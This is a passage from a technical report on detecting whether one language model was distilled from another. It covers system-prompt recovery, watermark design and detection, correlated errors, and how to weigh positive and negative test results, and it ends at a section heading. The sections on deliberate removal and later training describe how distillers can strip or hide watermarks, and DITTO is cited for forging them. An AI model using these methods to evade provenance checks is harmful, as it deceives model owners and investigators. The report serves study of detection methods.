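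The information is in the data, though, for someone who has the teacher's original model. Hu and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under mild conditions, no other system prompt makes the numbers as probable as the one the teacher actually had. They used the model's weights to search for that prompt in three stages:

1. They optimised a string of artificial token vectors, which need not match any real words, until the numbers became as probable as possible.
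2. They put this string in place of the system prompt and asked the model to repeat its instructions in words.
3. They built up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that made the numbers most probable.

The resulting prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For one set of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method worked even on some data that had failed to pass the trait to a student. Amjith and colleagues instead compared each student's weights before and after training, and identified the trait of nearly every student. An outside observer usually has neither the training data nor the weights.

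A tester who has only the suspect model could run the transfer test described above, but would have to train the model, not just query it. An open-weight model's licence has to allow this, while a closed model's owner has to agree to it or offer fine-tuning as a service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models. A tester who doesn't know the rank or the learning rate can't tell whether a failed transfer reflects the model's origin or the settings. The test also needs control students for comparison and a lot of data. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

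The tester must also decide what counts as a transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained after training, always using students with the same base as their teacher. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Sometimes the student picks up the subject but not the attitude. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. Checking only for the exact preference could therefore miss a real transfer, but accepting any related change will produce more false positives.

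## Marks planted in a teacher's outputs

Most of the traces described so far are accidents of training, but a company can also deliberately plant a pattern in its model's text and later look for it in other companies' models. The usual choice is a watermark. Many providers now need one anyway, because the EU has required them to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark. The watermark is also in text from the API, where a competitor would collect training data.

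### Favoured tokens and the detector's count

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "grey" or "overcast". A random number normally determines the choice, but a watermark uses a secret key instead.

In a simple scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a hash function turns the key and the last few tokens, called the window, into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The software uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then adds a fixed amount to the logit of every favoured token.

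If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "overcast" is favoured, adding 2 to its logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The mark has much less effect when one word is nearly certain. If the right word has a probability of 99% and all the alternatives are favoured, its probability falls only to about 93%. Short, factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than ordinary prose.

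Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured tokens in a text. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is favoured at each step and $G$ of the text's $T$ tokens are favoured, the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, with half the vocabulary favoured, about 500 tokens should be favoured ones. A count of 550 gives $z = 50/\sqrt{250} \approx 3.2$, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

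### Marks that preserve the model's probabilities

Raising some logits changes what a model tends to write and can make the text worse. Distortion-free watermarks avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe Meta's version, which builds on a method called Gumbel-max. The key and the window give every token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

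$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The values are then 0.32 and 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". Across many keys and windows, "grey" still wins 60% of the time.

The detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text averages more because the rule tends to pick tokens with high $R$. In this example, "overcast" adds about 1.20. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that works on the same principle but picks each token through a series of knockout rounds.

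These marks seem to reduce quality only slightly. Sander and colleagues tested a Qwen model on 12 benchmarks, and at their lower temperature setting it averaged 70.6% both with and without the watermark. With the watermark, it scored about two points lower on two coding tests, partly because it left out lines that import standard tools. When people compared 6,000 pairs of answers, they preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

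### How a student picks up the mark

The key doesn't change from one reply to the next, so a given window always favours the same tokens. If the key favours "overcast" after "cold and", the teacher's text will contain "cold and overcast" more often than the teacher's own probabilities would produce. A student trained on that text learns the same bias without access to the key. This also happens with distortion-free marks, because their effects cancel out only over many keys and a provider normally uses one or two.

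The student learns the habit only for windows that are common in its training text. The favoured tokens after "cold and" are unrelated to those after "warm and", so the student can't generalise from one to the other. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible windows of one token, about a billion of two and about 33 trillion of three. Each longer window recurs less often, so the student learns less of the mark. But providers have reason to avoid very short windows, because a window that keeps recurring pushes the model towards the same word each time.

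In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that a watermark inherited from a teacher's outputs can be detected in a student language model. They took the term "radioactive" from earlier work on marked images. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a watermark with a two-token window, and trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The strength of the evidence depended on the share of marked text, the tester's access to the student, and whether the teacher's owner had kept the replies it sent to the student's developer.

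| Access to the student | Owner kept the replies? | Share of training text marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for supplied text | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| Probabilities for supplied text | No | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
| Text only | No | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

If the tester can see the student's next-token predictions, they run marked teacher text through the student and check at each position whether the most likely next token is a favoured one. This recreates the windows of preceding tokens in which the student could have learned the mark. If the tester can see only the text the student writes, they prompt the student, collect about 1.5 million tokens of replies and score only the tokens that follow windows common in the teacher's text.

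The tester has to exclude some tokens to avoid false alarms. If the prompt contains marked text, even a model that never trained on such text may copy phrases from it and produce too many favoured tokens. Repeated phrases also overstate the evidence, because the test counts the same chance match many times. Without these exclusions, a model that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ in the text-only test. When the researchers scored each combination of window and token only once and ignored windows that were in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

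Window length mattered as much as the theory suggests. In a text-only test of students trained entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for a window of one token, $10^{-10}$ for two and 0.04 for four. Further training on human-written conversations weakened the mark but didn't remove it. For a student trained on 10% marked text, the typical p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$ when the tester had the student's probabilities.

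### Comparing text through a clean model

*Watermark Basins*, a paper from Meta published in October 2026, describes a text-only test called WM-Basin that doesn't need the same windows to recur. The researchers first trained two copies of a base model on the same teacher's answers, one on marked text and one on unmarked text. They then subtracted what the two copies had learned in common, which left a direction in which only the watermark had moved the weights. A small further change along this direction erased the mark, but the mark stayed detectable after much larger changes in the direction of ordinary learning. The "basin" is the region of possible weights in which the mark survives.

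An outsider can't see the suspect's weights, so the test uses a clean model, called the probe, to turn text into something comparable. For any text, the tester can calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that text more probable. Texts that carry the same mark should push the probe in slightly similar directions. The test has four steps:

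1. The teacher answers 512 questions under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public. The tester averages the gradients for each key.
2. The suspect answers 1,900 other questions on the same subject, and the tester averages the gradients of its answers in the same way.
3. The tester removes the 100 directions in which 43 unrelated public models vary most. These directions mainly reflect the subject, the format and ordinary language.
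4. The tester measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches each key's, using cosine similarity, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

The third step matters because the mark is tiny compared with everything else in the text. Suppose the suspect's gradient is (10, 1, 0.5), the real key's is (10, 1, 0) and a decoy's is (10, 0, 1), where the first number reflects the text's subject. The suspect's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the real key's and 0.994 with the decoy's. After the tester removes the first number from all three, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.45.

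The p-value is calculated from the real key's rank among the decoys, with the formula Chen and Du used for shadow models. It is valid because the provider drew the real key at random in the same way as the decoys. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues is valid by the same reasoning.

The researchers trained 1,200 students for each window length. The students came from 24 models and learned from a DeepSeek model's mathematical reasoning. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected many more of the students than the text-only test from 2024 did.

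| Window | WM-Basin | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 79% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The advantage also held for other watermarks. When the teacher used SynthID-Text with a three-token window, WM-Basin detected 78% of students, while the earlier test detected 4%. Building the set of reference directions took about 450 hours on one GPU, but the tester can reuse the set, and each further suspect takes less than two hours.

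The paper is only partly right to attribute most of the misses to students that hadn't learned the task, and to argue that avoiding detection means giving up the ability that motivated the distillation. The students that learned least were hard to detect, although the earlier test did much better on some of them. But students built from Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, and WM-Basin detected only 24% of these students with a three-token window.

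The test also requires a large share of the student's training data to be marked. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and it detected more than 90% of students only when at least 75% was marked. A commercial developer who mixes several sources may well stay below 75%. The tester must also guess the right subject. The students had all learned from one collection of mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 1%, even with a one-token window, the test detected every student on new questions from that collection, but only 14% on a simpler mathematics set and 1% on general conversation.

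### What later training does to the mark

Developers rarely release a student straight after distillation. Storing the weights at lower precision hardly affected WM-Basin, as long as the student still worked well. Further training on clean text weakened detection much more. The table shows the share of students detected with a three-token window at a false positive rate of 1%. Before any further training, WM-Basin detected about 95%.

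| Further training on unmarked data | WM-Basin, text only | Earlier test, text only | Test with the student's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about code and science | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Mathematics in eight languages | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 93% | 0% | 100% |

After the first two kinds of training, the mark was almost undetectable in the students' text but still present in their weights. These took only 1,900 and 1,206 examples, so an honest developer could easily hide the mark by accident. Reinforcement learning changed the weights far less, although the researchers tested it on no more than 20 students per condition. The last column is a best case because the tester fed the students the exact texts they had trained on, which a provider that hadn't kept its replies could not do. Still, if a suspect model's weights are open, a negative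 result from text alone shouldn't end the investigation.

### Designing a mark for the student to learn

An ordinary watermark helps people recognise text, and the student inherits it only as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a mark to be learned. They use a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student, and change the teacher's logit for each token $t$ in proportion to

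$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $S$ is the favoured list, the double-struck term is 1 for a favoured token and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the proxy's total probability for the list. If $L$ is 0.5, a favoured token with probability 0.4 gets +0.20, while an obscure favoured word with probability 0.001 gets only +0.0005. The simple scheme would raise both by the same amount, which can produce odd words that the student is unlikely to learn anyway.

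To test a student, they measure the average share $g$ of favoured tokens in $n$ different contexts and calculate a cautious p-value, $e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the expected share. If the expected share is 50% and the tester finds 52% in 10,000 contexts, the p-value is about 0.0003. In one comparison on school mathematics, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the new mark gave a p-value of 0.01 and the simple scheme 0.09. The new mark still reduces quality somewhat. The researchers expect a provider to mark only its answers to requests that look like attempts at distillation. The student would then have a mixture of marked and unmarked text, which would make the mark harder to detect.

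Another experimental method from 2026 ties the mark to the teacher's internal activity. Its designers pick some of the teacher's neurons and, for each one, use a secret key to label each of 256 tokens plus or minus. They then fine-tune the teacher so that when a neuron is active, its plus tokens become slightly more probable and its minus tokens slightly less. To test a suspect model, they compare its token probabilities in contexts where the teacher's neuron is active with those in contexts where the neuron is inactive. If the shifts match the real key much better than 1,000 random keys, the suspect has probably learned from the teacher.

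The evidence for this method is weak. A Qwen2.5-1.5B student trained on the full probabilities of a marked Qwen2.5-7B teacher passed the test, but a student trained only on the teacher's text did not reach the threshold the designers set. The text-only student's p-value was 0.012, rising to 0.035 after they subtracted the shifts found in the unmarked teacher. A competitor normally gets only text, and the test needs the suspect model's probabilities. The results also come from one small pair of models in the same family, so they don't show that the method would work against a real competitor.

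A mark can also reach a student that is never trained on the teacher's text. In some training methods, the student generates its own answers and another model only scores them. *Radioactive Feedback* reports that small, keyed preferences in those scores left a mark on students that was detectable in both the form of their answers and how they solved problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

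### Deliberate removal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a distiller could remove the watermark without losing what the student learns from the teacher. They tried changing the training text before distillation and counteracting the watermark in the trained student. General paraphrasing weakened strong watermarks but did not remove them. Two methods that targeted the watermark itself brought detection results close to those for unwatermarked models, and one did so with little loss of ability. The experiments covered one teacher, two small students and mostly English text.

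They also found that marks can weaken each other without anyone trying to remove them. When a student learned from two teachers with different watermarks, the p-value for one mark rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-8}$, and for the other from about $10^{-10}$ to 0.003. Part of this weakening is dilution, since each teacher supplied only half of the data. Such mixtures are probably common and will become more so as more providers mark their text.

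*Watermark Basins* answers some of this criticism. Pan and colleagues could not detect either of their two watermarks in a million tokens of student text when the window was three tokens long, whereas WM-Basin still detected most SynthID-Text students at that length. But it doesn't solve the problem of rewritten training data. In a supplementary experiment, the mark remained in the student's weights but could be hard to detect in its text, as with further clean training.

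### Planted marks and unplanned traces

The main advantage of a planted mark is its random key. Independent models may share phrases, errors or sentence patterns for many reasons, and a tester who relies on these has to estimate how often that happens. A preference for tokens chosen at random with a secret key should appear in an independent model only by chance. A test for the mark can therefore give valid p-values without a large collection of independent models.

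But a particular key can have a high false positive rate even when the average across keys is low, as the key that flagged 18 of 30 clean models showed. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the typical key in *Watermark Basins* flagged 4.3% of clean results, but the worst of 1,000 keys flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the window. Some of that spread is chance, since the worst key in a test of that size would flag about 13.5% even if every key worked as intended. A provider can reduce the risk by testing its key on clean models before using it.

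Unplanned traces need no preparation, whereas a provider has to plant a mark before the copying starts. Text that a competitor collected earlier will never contain the mark. Anthropic is adding watermarks to older Claude models, but for six of them the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. Unplanned traces also leave the teacher's text unchanged, although the quality tests suggest that a distortion-free mark lowers quality very little.

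Anyone with enough access to the models can test for unplanned traces. A watermark test requires the key or the cooperation of the teacher's owner, so in a dispute the owner, as the accuser, controls the evidence. An independent examiner could run the test under supervision, but publishing the key would make the mark easy to fake.

Keeping the key secret doesn't fully prevent imitation either. *DITTO* (2025) shows that a mark that a student inherits can help make another model's text look like it came from the marked teacher. If such text got into a third company's training data, a test could point to a teacher the company had never used.

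Even a genuine mark shows only that the student learned from marked text, not how its developer obtained that text. A faint mark, like a model giving the wrong name for itself, could come from chatbot replies on the web or from hired workers who used a chatbot to write training examples. Text that the teacher edited or translated can also carry the mark. The share of training text that was marked could help distinguish these cases, but the p-value doesn't measure that share because it also depends on how much text was tested.

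## How models come to resemble each other without direct distillation

If model C writes like model A, C's developer may have trained it on A's replies. But both models may have learned from the same web pages or public dataset, or C may have learned from a third model that learned from A. Any of these histories can produce the same resemblance, so a tester needs to know how similar models become without direct distillation.

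### Shared data and shared judges

Developers collect much of their training text from the same parts of the web, and models trained on the same pages share facts, phrases and misconceptions. Shared training text alone can make two separately trained models agree as closely as a model and its derivative, as it did with the Pythia models.

The web also contains text that earlier models wrote or edited. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science papers. Writing complexity varied less in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although for the news articles the researchers could not show that AI use predicted the change. When they had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, the variation in complexity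 fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the collection. The study did not test how such writing affects later models, but a model that can learn a chatbot's name from web pages can probably learn some of its style too.

Chatbot text on the web could mislead even a test that uses a reference model. Rawat and colleagues' method subtracts the loss of an earlier version of the suspect model. If the earlier version was trained on pages collected in 2022 and the suspect on pages collected in 2025, the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of three years of chatbot text, and the tester may mistake a change in the web for distillation.

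Public datasets written by models are a more direct route. A developer who wants mathematics problems with solutions can download Nemotron-PrismMath, which Nvidia made with two Qwen models and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If two companies train models on it, those models may acquire some of the same habits, and a tester who compares only the two could wrongly conclude that one was distilled from the other. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, counted the cases in which one model wrote, filtered, rewrote or judged data for another, and found that developers rely on a few models for much of this work. They found 70 uses of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 43 of DeepSeek-R1 and 36 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

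Models can also become similar without training on the same text. In preference training, a model writes its own answers, a judge (often another model) scores them, and the model is trained to write answers that score higher. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was the judge in some of the training of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and that a judge built from a larger Qwen3 model scored answers for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. If both judges give higher scores to answers with numbered steps and a closing summary, both models will use them more, although neither was trained on the other's text. Adhikesaven and colleagues don't measure how much the judges change the models' outputs.

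Two models also agree whenever they both answer correctly. This happens more often as models improve, so the best models will all look related to a tester who counts matching answers.

### Similar replies to open-ended prompts

A prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no correct answer, so two models can't give similar replies just because both are right. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 such prompts to more than 70 models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between replies. Among the 25 models they report in most detail, the average similarity between replies from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82.

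DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had a similarity score of 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and even the least similar pairs scored about 0.71, so the similarity to GPT-4o is not by itself good evidence of distillation. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but may include shared data or synthetic text.

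The scores also look more striking than they should because Jiang and colleagues compare them only with scores for replies to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer baseline of replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these replies had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which is about the bottom of the range for different models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. Replies from a single model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

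In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people by giving 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages that human volunteers had already answered. Replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for replies from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave replies that were more alike than the people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. In Basque, the people's replies were more alike than the models'.

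The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because the models' replies were about four times as long as the human ones and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for repetition within one model. Still, if a tester uses human writing as the baseline, nearly every pair of models will look suspiciously similar. Other models' replies to the same prompts are a better baseline.

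### Why a rare mistake tells more

The likelihood ratio measures how much a shared answer is worth as evidence. It is the probability of the answer if the suspect descends from the source, divided by its probability if the suspect does not. Multiplying the prior odds of descent by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the source has given each of the following answers:

| Source's answer | Chance that a descendant repeats it | Chance that an unrelated model gives it | Likelihood ratio |
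|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an easy question | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Popular mistake | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Rare mistake | 30% | 1% | 30 |

A descendant model is least likely to repeat rare mistakes, but when it does repeat one, that is by far the best evidence of descent, because an unrelated model hardly ever makes the same mistake.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

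A tester who ignores how often unrelated models share wrong answers will greatly overstate the evidence of copying. Suppose a suspect shares ten wrong answers with the source, and a true copy would always share them. If unrelated models chose at random among three wrong options, the ten matches would multiply the odds of copying by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If unrelated models instead pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, the figure is $(1/0.6)^{10}$, or about 165, and even that assumes the matches are independent. Agreement was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, where models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was tempting. At that rate, one shared error multiplies the odds by at most 1.15.

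More accurate models also make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimated that on HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 points more often than otherwise similar pairs. In the Hugging Face data, accuracy mattered less than a shared company or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* studied 130 models and also found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve. It compared models only across developers to avoid the effects of distillation, but this doesn't rule out that a developer trained on a rival's text.

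Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the part of shared error that comes from error rates and the part that comes from correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

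If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, they will both accept the same 1% of false claims. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the average correlation was 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Those correlations would raise the shared 1% to 3.3% and 4.2%. Most of the excess over chance therefore appears even between families, so a tester can't take it as a sign of common descent. In the experiments, same-family and different-family pairs differed by about one percentage point, and which was higher depended on the method of reading the activations.

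Correlation also reduces the value of having many control models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* had nine models judge the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Similarly, a tester who compares a suspect model with nine unrelated models may have the equivalent of only two or three independent controls.

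Pairwise correlations can understate how often a group of models fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help? (2026)* studied 67 models and found that all of them failed the same open-ended mathematics and programming questions 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. But models can fail the same question with different wrong answers. A long calculation has countless possible wrong answers, so two models producing the same incorrect seven-digit number is much better evidence of a connection than both choosing the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question.

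Very high agreement on errors can still reveal a connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or some 3,100, and their answers differed on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Ordinary convergence can't explain agreement this close, and distillation can't easily explain it either, since a student usually keeps many errors of its own. Shared weights or a mistake in the leaderboard's records would fit better.

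### Indirect descent and several teachers

Adhikesaven and colleagues used a program called ModSleuth to measure how interconnected these histories are. It reads a model's public documentation and code, lists the models and datasets used to make it, and repeats the search for each of those. They applied it to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. Another AI model checked the results against the cited pages and confirmed 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. A wider count of 1,654 dependencies included 350 in which developers had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and only 28 in which one model inherited another's weights. At least three quarters of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made it.

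Some of these links are easy to miss. The main paper on DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI, states that OpenAI models generated the model's training data. An appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another institute system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A test that found traces of Claude in DR Tulu could therefore be right even if nobody intended to distil Claude.

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has a connection to Meta's Llama that is harder to detect. Developers used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier helped choose pages for FineMath, one of SmolLM3's training datasets. Llama influenced which text SmolLM3 learned from but didn't write that text, so comparing the two models' wording would probably not reveal the connection.

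ModSleuth can find only what developers have published somewhere, so these counts are a lower limit and don't show how common secret dependencies are. Even some of the developers hadn't known about particular links. A model with few recorded dependencies may have a developer who publishes little.

Indirect inheritance makes it hard to identify a model's teacher. Suppose model A begins 40% of its replies with a certain phrase that unrelated models use 2% of the time. Model B trains on A's text and uses the phrase in 30% of replies, and model C trains on B's text and uses it in 20%. If the candidate set contains A but not B, A will look like C's teacher, although C's developer never queried A. If the set contains both, B will probably rank as the closest match, and the tester may never notice A's indirect influence.

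Rawat and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The highest-ranked candidate sources were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. OpenAI might have trained on text from either, but the researchers had also found signs that both may have learned from o1, whose text OpenAI could have used itself. In that case, GPT-OSS would resemble R1 and QwQ because all of them learned from o1, and o1 might still rank low because its full reasoning traces are hidden. The test also used the much older GPT-2 XL as its reference model because there was no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS. The researchers consider the result highly uncertain.

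A test for distillation can miss every teacher when a model has several. The detection rule of Rawat and colleagues requires the leading candidate to be well ahead of the runner-up. If a suspect model has a gain of 0.30 over the reference model on text from each of two teachers, and 0.05 on text from every other candidate, the lead is zero and the test reports no distillation. A method that scores each candidate separately is more likely to detect both teachers. The developers of Dream-7B trained it on replies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that this training moved its sentence patterns towards both. However, Jang and colleagues already knew which models were the teachers, so the experiment doesn't show that their method would have found the right number of teachers.

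A developer may also have one model rewrite another's text. In the polishing experiments of Sourati and colleagues, the rewritten texts kept nearly all of their meaning but became more uniform in style. If the same happens here, a style test would probably point to the model that rewrote the text, while shared factual errors might still point to the model that first wrote it.

When the true teacher is missing from the candidate set, a test may identify a related model instead. Adding candidates helps only up to a point, because SCOUT compares the suspect's distance from each candidate with its average distance from the others. Suppose the suspect is 0.40 from its teacher and 0.50 from each of three other candidates, so it is closer to the teacher than average by 0.10. If the tester adds a newer release of the teacher that is 0.20 from the suspect, the average falls to 0.425 and the difference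 shrinks to 0.025, which makes the teacher much harder to identify even though the suspect is still 0.40 from it.

### What a positive result is worth

The probability test described earlier detected 13 of 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher and calibrated the test without any of its students, it wrongly identified another teacher for 5 of the 19. A positive result is therefore 2.6 times as likely when the teacher is in the candidate set as when it isn't. If the prior probability that the set includes the teacher is 10%, a positive result raises it to 22%. A prior of 50% rises to 72%.

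When the calibration did include other students of the same teacher, there were no false detections in 19 tests. By the same calculation as for the ten clean models earlier, the true false detection rate could be as high as 14.6%. The table shows how much the result depends on this rate, holding the rate of correct detections at 13 in 19.

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 10% becomes | Prior of 50% becomes |
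|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (5 in 19) | 2.6 | 22% | 72% |
| 14.6% (upper limit after 0 in 19) | 4.7 | 34% | 82% |
| 1% | 68 | 88% | 99% |

To raise the probability of distillation from 10% to 95%, the test would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%. Showing that its rate is that low would require testing about 750 independent models without a false positive.

The ratio of 2.6 is imprecise because there were so few students. Its standard 95% interval is about 1.2 to 5.9, so a prior of 10% could rise to anywhere from 11% to 39%. The 19 tests also weren't really independent, because the students shared three teachers and four base models, and four of the five false detections involved the same teacher. The limit of 14.6% is therefore probably too low.

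The experiment also differs from most real disputes. All 19 students had learned from some teacher, so the five errors measure only how often the test picks the wrong teacher, not how often it would flag a model that had no teacher or had only picked up chatbot text from the web.

A second test adds less evidence if it tends to make errors on the same models as the first. If two tests each had a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and made independent errors, two positive results would have a combined ratio of 6.8 and raise the probability of distillation from 10% to 43%. But two tests that both respond to writing style may be wrong about the same models. If their results had a correlation of 0.5 within both the distilled and non-distilled groups, Gorbett and colleagues' formula would give a combined ratio of only 3.5 and a probability of 28%. A tester gains more by combining different kinds of evidence,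 such as writing style and rare factual errors.

The prior also depends on the exact claim. Many developers use data from other models, so it may be quite likely that a new model learned something from a well-known model's text. It is less likely that its developer secretly collected that text from a particular company's API, so that claim remains less probable after the same test result.

### What a negative result is worth

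By the same figures, a negative result proves little. The test missed 6 of the 19 students and correctly named no teacher in 14 of the 19 cases that left out the true one. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is therefore 6/14, or 0.43, which lowers a prior of 50% to 30% and a prior of 10% to just under 5%.

For some teachers, a negative result barely changes the probability of distillation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct leaves a faint signal, and the test missed six of its seven students. Even if the test never made a false detection, a negative result would lower the probability that a suspected student was distilled from Llama only from 50% to 46%. Hidden reasoning can also make a negative result uninformative, as the test's failure without R1's reasoning traces showed.

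Further training doesn't always remove a teacher's influence. Jang and colleagues followed 13 public models through their later training. On mathematics questions, every version saved after distillation was still closer to the teacher's sentence patterns, relative to those of other candidate teachers, than the model was before distillation. But the researchers knew which teacher to look for and could compare against earlier versions. Since later training on another model's text can hide the first teacher's influence, they warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

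A tester can make a negative result more informative by checking whether the test would have detected distillation. They could distil a few students from the suspected teacher, using a base model like the suspect's, and then mix in other data and continue training as a commercial developer might. The suspect's negative result is real evidence against distillation from that teacher if the test detects nearly all of these students, but weak evidence if it misses most of them.

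## Public accusations and the evidence behind them

An accusation of distillation usually combines four claims: someone collected a model's outputs, they did so for the accused company, the company trained a model on those outputs, and it had no right to do so. The tests in earlier sections mostly address the third claim. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, accusers relied far more on records from the company whose model was queried than on such tests, and journalists added developers' own documents as evidence.

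| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Certain accounts collected certain outputs | Whether anyone trained a model on them, and which model | The provider, and anyone it gives the logs to |
| Documents | A developer states that it trained on another model's outputs | Whether it did the same for models it didn't document | Anyone, if the document is public |
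| Model behaviour | The suspect resembles one candidate more than the others | Whether the resemblance came directly from that candidate, and how the developer got the text | Anyone with enough access to the models |

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

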